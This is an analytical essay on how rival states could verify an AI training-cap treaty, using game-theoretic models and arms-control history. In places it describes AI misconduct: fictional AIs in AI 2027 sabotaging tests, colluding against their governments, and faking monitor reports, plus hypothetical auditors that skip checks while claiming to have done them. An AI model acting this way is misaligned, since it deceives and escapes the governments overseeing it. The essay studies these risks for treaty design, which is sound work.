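The second ending also illustrates the regress. American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests that the Chinese can run in their own data centres, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2, which has been running security at those data centres, might have sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further. Lie detectors for the human negotiators would not have helped, because China would not trust an American one, and China's AIs might rig a Chinese one.

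An appendix to *AI 2027* argues for building an enforcer this way. Once people can reliably make a superintelligent AI follow a company's rules, they can make it follow a treaty. The two countries could then replace their AIs gradually. If one broke the deal 30 per cent of the way through, it would have to fight the new AIs in its own data centres as well as its rival. Later, the new AIs in each country would be required to hunt for hidden data centres there, so cheating would become steadily more dangerous.

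This argument depends on solving the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, which is impossible today, according to the appendix. China hasn't solved it in either ending, and the Americans haven't in the first. The scenario is fiction and can't show how likely such a betrayal would be. But the betrayal it describes is worse than a failed treaty, because Consensus-1 ends up controlling both countries' machines. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario, Consensus-1 enforces property rights with a robotic police force.

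### Proving intentions by building a successor

The idea behind Consensus-1 is older than the scenario. By 2009 Wei Dai was writing about how AI agents might merge their goals, and he discussed the idea in online debates about how such agents could trust each other. An agent can show another its source code, but it can't easily prove that it will run that code. A reader of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* contrasts this with building a new agent, whose goals its builder knows for certain.

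Two agents could therefore negotiate a set of rules and build a new agent that follows them, with each watching the whole construction. They would then hand over everything they control to the new agent and shut down. Neither would have to trust the other to keep its promises, because neither would still be running.

Participants in these debates described a simple version as a game. Each player submits a program to a secure workshop, which builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player then decides whether to hand its resources to a machine. Suppose the United States and China submit the same program, which keeps the training cap if both have handed over their resources and otherwise races. With the values from the first section, each country gets 3 if both hand over their resources. If China holds back, the machine races for the United States, and China gets at most 1. Neither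 country gains by backing out, even at the last moment.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes a secure workshop, which the rivals lack. They would need to trust its tools, its chips and the people who run it.

What the workshop builds also matters. Someone who writes a short program may know what it will do, but the makers of a trained model can't be sure. *AI 2027* points out that a company can write down the goals it wants a model to have and train it on them, but can't check whether the training worked. The reader's contrast between showing code and building an agent therefore doesn't hold for today's AI. Two governments could build a model together, watch every step, and still not know what goals it has.

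The handover is another weak point. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could change something important in its surroundings before making itself transparent. A state could similarly hide chips or weapons before construction began, so that it could still fight after its official AI had shut down. If one side's AI were much more capable than the other's, it might also hide something in the successor even while the other side was watching.

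The same essay sketches an arrangement without a single arbitrator. Agent A might trust agent B because they share many parts, and B might trust C because they have worked together for a long time. A and C could then make agreements through B. But if each link is 90 per cent reliable, a chain of two is only 81 per cent reliable, and B could mislead both A and C.

### Whether AI auditors would collude

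Governments that use AIs to audit the enforcer would have to worry that those AIs might collude, as well as make ordinary mistakes. The American and Chinese AIs might make a deal with each other instead of obeying their own governments, as the two AIs do in the first ending of *AI 2027*. No experiment has shown this happening between rival states' systems.

Auditors could also lose their independence without colluding, if one followed another's bad example. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI auditor working alone has a 2 per cent chance of skipping a difficult check and claiming to have done it, and that the chance rises to 40 per cent if it sees another auditor do the same.

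Two auditors who never communicated would both cheat 0.04 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If the second could see the first's work, the figure would be 0.8 per cent (0.02 × 0.4), or 20 times as high. The governments would think they had two independent opinions, although the first had largely shaped the second.

American and Chinese auditors might be less willing to follow a bad example, because they would be told to find fault with each other's work. Full collusion would require the AIs to recognise a common interest and hide it from both governments.

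Keeping the auditors apart should prevent most copying. Each could work on a separate network and commit to its findings before seeing anyone else's. Using models from different makers would also help, though they may have learned from much of the same text. In *AI 2027*, the Americans expose Agent-4 by isolating several copies of it and asking them all the same questions. The copies still give the same obvious excuse, that the research is too complicated for humans to understand, but their stories contradict each other when the questions become more detailed. Real models might be harder to catch, but separate auditors would find it difficult to keep a lie consistent if they had to invent it on the spot.

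The governments could also use an older, weaker AI that they trust more to watch the stronger ones, much as a slow, simple compiler can check a fast one. The compiler test works because comparing two files is easy, even when the compilers are complicated, but judging a stronger AI's work may be as hard as doing it. In the first ending, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but then falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless, and the weaker monitors can't tell that the report is false.

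An AI auditor is most useful when both governments can check its results without trusting it. If it produces a record that makes the enforcer give a wrong verdict, both can test the enforcer on that record. If it writes a formal proof, both can run their own checkers. They have to trust the auditor only when it reports searching the trained model for a hidden loyalty and finding nothing.

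## How much doubt a party can accept and still sign

The United States and China will each have some doubt about the enforcer of the training cap, however many seals, audits and proofs they collect. That doubt need not stop them from signing, because going without a deal is dangerous too. People who expect AI systems to build such deals argue that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than no deal. A government can roughly estimate how good the verification must be.

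### The break-even point

Suppose a government values a working deal at *D*, no deal at *N*, and a deal that its rival has secretly rigged at *B*. If the chance of rigging is *p*, signing is worth (1 − *p*)*D* + *pB* on average. The government should sign if this is more than *N*, which means

*p* < (*D* − *N*) ÷ (*D* − *B*).

Suppose an enforcer only reports breaches, with *D* = 100, *N* = 40 and *B* = 0. The government should sign if the chance of rigging is below 60 ÷ 100, or 60 per cent. It could therefore be right to sign even if it thought its rival had probably rigged the system.

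If the enforcer can shut down data centres, a rigged one could cripple the country in a crisis. If that lowers *B* to −500, the limit becomes 60 ÷ 600, or 10 per cent. The more harm a rigged enforcer could do, the more certain each government has to be that it isn't rigged. A powerful enforcer may also make the deal work better, but even if that doubled *D* to 200, the limit would rise only to 23 per cent.

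The limit also depends on what a government expects without a deal. If it expects to lose the race badly and puts *N* at −200, it can accept a 50 per cent chance of rigging even with the powerful enforcer. A government that expects to win and puts *N* at 80 can accept only about 3 per cent. Both have to sign, so the evidence must be good enough for the more confident one.

A low limit is also harder to apply. If a government's experts put the chance of rigging between 2 and 30 per cent, the government can safely sign up to the reporting system but can't tell whether to accept the powerful one.

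The values of *D*, *N* and *B* are political judgements, so engineers cannot supply them. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

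### How much cheating the enforcer has to catch

Even an honest enforcer will miss some breaches. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) show with a mathematical model that monitoring never has to be perfect if it has no harmful side effects. A country that benefits from a deal has something to lose if its rival catches it cheating, so a moderate risk of getting caught may be enough to deter it.

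*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries pause AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that secretly carries on gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the rival does and restarts the race. With a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. If the chance is higher, cheating is worth less.

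But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The deterrent works only on a government that values the outcomes as Gan assumes and does the same calculation. To bring a cheat's chance of success below 10 per cent, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, over three times the most either would pay for in Gan's example.

Monitoring that is good enough when the parties sign may not stay that way. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it began cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. This leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating, and after nearly 19 months the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the countries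 gain from the deal. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out a deal from the start. These figures depend on values Gan chose for illustration, and the model leaves out false alarms.

### A model of when a country would break the deal

Aarne and Petrie made a simpler model for agreements that rely on flexHEG chips. Two rivals have a deal, and each considers whether to break it first. Keeping the deal is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. If someone breaks the deal, the race that follows ends in a catastrophe, also worth 0 to both, with probability *c*. Otherwise, the country that broke it first wins with probability *q*. The deal is stable if

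*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the deal and that *c* is at least 10 per cent. (Their main text has "at least" 1.5 times, but the calculation requires "at most".) A country would then need about a 74 per cent chance of winning to make breaking the deal worthwhile. They think chips that report on their own work could expose cheating quickly enough to make such good odds very unlikely.

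They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled this because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than AI development in general, and could also lead to a great-power war. Their value for winning is a compromise between the values different states might give it. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10, while one content with what it has would put it near 1.

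The result is sensitive to that compromise. The table gives the chance of winning at which breaking the deal starts to pay.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If the figure is below 50 per cent, an even race would be worth more than the deal, so the deal would collapse even if the enforcer detected cheating instantly. An ambitious government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely is therefore a poor partner, however good the monitoring.

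The leader in AI may also have little reason to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize of 1.5, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the deal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could offer concessions to make up the difference.

The paper acknowledges several simplifications in its model. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, and most governments would surely disagree. If defeat were worth 0.3, breaking the deal would become the better choice at 68 per cent instead of 74. The model also allows only two actions, keeping or breaking the deal, whereas real countries might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways around the chips. It implies that if a race is dangerous enough, nobody would start one even if victory were certain. In reality, a country with a huge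 lead could slow down and make its own development safer. The model also assumes that the monitoring system reports truthfully.

A country may also be unwilling to punish a rival for cheating. Aarne and Petrie assume that it will rejoin the race once it catches its rival cheating, so a more dangerous race always makes the deal more stable. Gan doubts it would, because if racing is very likely to end in catastrophe, the country may be better off letting the cheat win. With Gan's other values unchanged, that becomes true once a two-way race carries more than a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. No amount of monitoring would deter a rival that realised this.

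### Reporting breaches or punishing them automatically

Aarne and Petrie prefer agreements that only report breaches because, in their model, a party gains less by cheating first when its rival is free to use its own chips to join the race at once. Suppose the first to cheat wins 55 per cent of the time under the reporting agreement and 80 per cent under automatic rules. With a prize of 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.74 under the reporting agreement and 1.08 under automatic rules, so only the reporting agreement is stable.

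However, reporting agreements can end more abruptly, in a race, because both countries have many unrestricted chips that they can immediately use for everything the deal prohibited. Aarne and Petrie point out that fear of this race might help hold the agreement together, though by Gan's reasoning it might also make a country reluctant to respond to cheating.

Automatic rules are more stable in one case, when a breach happens too fast for anyone to respond. If cheating for a few hours gave a country a 95 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.28 under a reporting agreement, whereas chips that refuse to run the forbidden program would prevent the attempt. In Gan's example, a secret programme needs months to overtake the leader, which favours reporting, but faster AI progress would shorten that time.

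Automatic rules also help when a country would be afraid to retaliate, because the enforcer can stop the cheat's chips without anyone restarting a dangerous race. The parties get this advantage only if they accept the more powerful system, for which the break-even chance of rigging was 10 per cent instead of 60.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman used their model mainly to explain why arms control so often fails. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn things that would help their country in a war. A deal needs enough monitoring to reassure one side, but not so much that it endangers the other. If the monitor must see at least 60 per cent of a site's records to be confident, and the host can safely show only 40 per cent, they can't agree on any level of monitoring, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

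They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. To be sure that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

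In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their land-based medium-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they considered the monitoring good enough.

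A data centre is a difficult case because the same chips may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. According to Daley, even simple reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the reports and extract more from them later with better AI. A host that fears this will release less data. The monitor then has more doubt and asks for more access, which makes the host even more suspicious. Better analysis tools can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

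Privacy-preserving verification could break this circle. Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired one method of comparing warheads, can also apply to computing. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who checks an AI's assessment of whether someone is fit for work without seeing the person's private data. A similar check on the training cap would hide a run's purpose and how the laboratory organised it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly recommends that countries use technologies that keep the details confidential when they declare how they use their chips. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a party was complying.

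These methods have limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites proofs that computations that rely on answers from an outside source are hard to check efficiently, even when privacy doesn't matter. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge proof restricts only what the proof itself reveals, so a rival can still combine the result with satellite images, power records and job advertisements. He considers it unproven that anyone could keep a large data centre's secrets separate from the evidence of compliance when the opponent is a state.

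The monitor also has to rely more on a device that shows it less, as with the information barriers in nuclear inspections. Privacy reduces the host's fear of spying but can raise the monitor's estimate of *p*, the chance that someone has rigged the system.

### Attacking before there is time to build trust

A country that is losing the race can sign, race on or attack its rival's data centres. Suppose it values a working deal at 100, a rigged one at −500, losing the race at −200 and an attack at −50. If it could only sign or race on, it could accept up to a 50 per cent chance of rigging. When it can also attack, the deal's expected value must exceed −50, so the limit falls to 25 per cent. A country that put the chance of rigging at 40 per cent would attack, although it would have signed if an attack had been impossible.

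As AI becomes more powerful, losing to a rival becomes worse, and both a deal and an attack look better by comparison. A government can order an attack quickly, but the joint designs, supervised factories and repeated audits that reduce doubt about an enforcer take years.

Poor information adds to the danger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines a proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for such a bid. Either side might also attack because it expected the other to. The article notes that chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms.

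Accurate monitoring would prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also cause a crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy the first artificial general intelligence. In the model, a disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it, so waiting doesn't protect either country from a reckless rival, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a country goes first. While neither country is close to deployment, reliable monitoring lets the leader slow down and work on safety. Near the end, the trailing country can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

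Tan's remedy is to share the prize. If the loser is sure to receive 40 per cent of the benefits, the prize has to be five times as large as it would without sharing before rushing to be first is worthwhile. With an equal split, rushing is never worthwhile. But the loser would have to believe that the winner will hand over its share, which may require a powerful enforcer. Tan also assumes that the race has already begun and that each side expects the other to continue. Aarne and Petrie start from a working agreement, so the risk of catastrophe restrains the countries in their model. Rivals therefore have good reason to make even a modest agreement while neither is close to winning.

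### Starting with less at stake

A modest agreement might at first only require the countries to report breaches, then add penalties once they trust the system. A government that put the chance of rigging at 20 per cent could accept the reporting stage, for which the limit was 60 per cent. The enforcer would record which data centres it would have shut down, and both sides could look for mistakes.

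A clean record would help, though perhaps not enough. If the reporting stage exposed half of all rigged systems, a clean record would reduce the doubt from 20 per cent to 11, still just above the limit for the powerful enforcer. But an enforcer built to wait for a crisis would behave perfectly until it had the power to do harm. A longer record would not expose it, so the parties would still have to examine its design, chips and training.

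Rivals also might not choose to start this way. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that periods of political uncertainty can lead to two kinds of agreement. States that had relied on informal understandings make lightly monitored deals, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, and might see little value in a deal that began with light monitoring.

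The parties could instead switch on penalties immediately but keep them small. If the enforcer could stop only a tenth of a country's chips for a week, a rigged one might be worth −50 instead of −500, and the acceptable chance of rigging would rise to 40 per cent. But small penalties deter less. If a cheat that is caught in Gan's example ended up with 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32 to 58 per cent. Daley suggests penalties could grow in steps, with closer inspections before a country loses access to its rival's markets.

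A trial period limits how long a mistake can last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a cap on training run for a fixed time, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. But companies may spend the last months of the term preparing to race, and anyone who wants the agreement to end will know when to lobby.

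A short term also offers some protection if monitoring fails. In Gan's example, a country that needs 12 months to overtake the leader can't do so during a six-month trial, even if nobody notices its cheating. The parties would have to look for hidden progress before each renewal, or the cheating could continue into the next term. By the end of the second year, overtaking takes less than six months, so a country could do it within a single term. Proceeding slowly therefore uses up some of the period in which a six-month term offers this protection.

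Finally, each country could keep its own system, and both systems would have to agree before anyone is punished. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes part of this arrangement. The United States and China would each check compliance independently, using their own intelligence services and everything a joint technical body collected. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, a promise also found in several older arms treaties.

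If penalties required both systems to flag a breach, a rival could not shut down American data centres without also corrupting the American system. The American government might then put the chance of a hostile shutdown at 2 per cent instead of 20, well within the 10 per cent limit. Honest mistakes would also be rarer. If each system wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful runs and their errors are independent, both will flag only one lawful run in 10,000. However, requiring both systems to agree would also mean catching fewer breaches. If each system independently catches 90 per cent of breaches, both will catch only 81 per cent.

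The greater weakness is that a government could protect its own breach by interfering with its own system, as it could if each country had a copy of the enforcer. If the two systems disagreed, the treaty could call for an inspection or release both countries from the cap. Automatic penalties would then fall mainly on violators that neither government wanted to protect, such as a company that secretly exceeded the cap.
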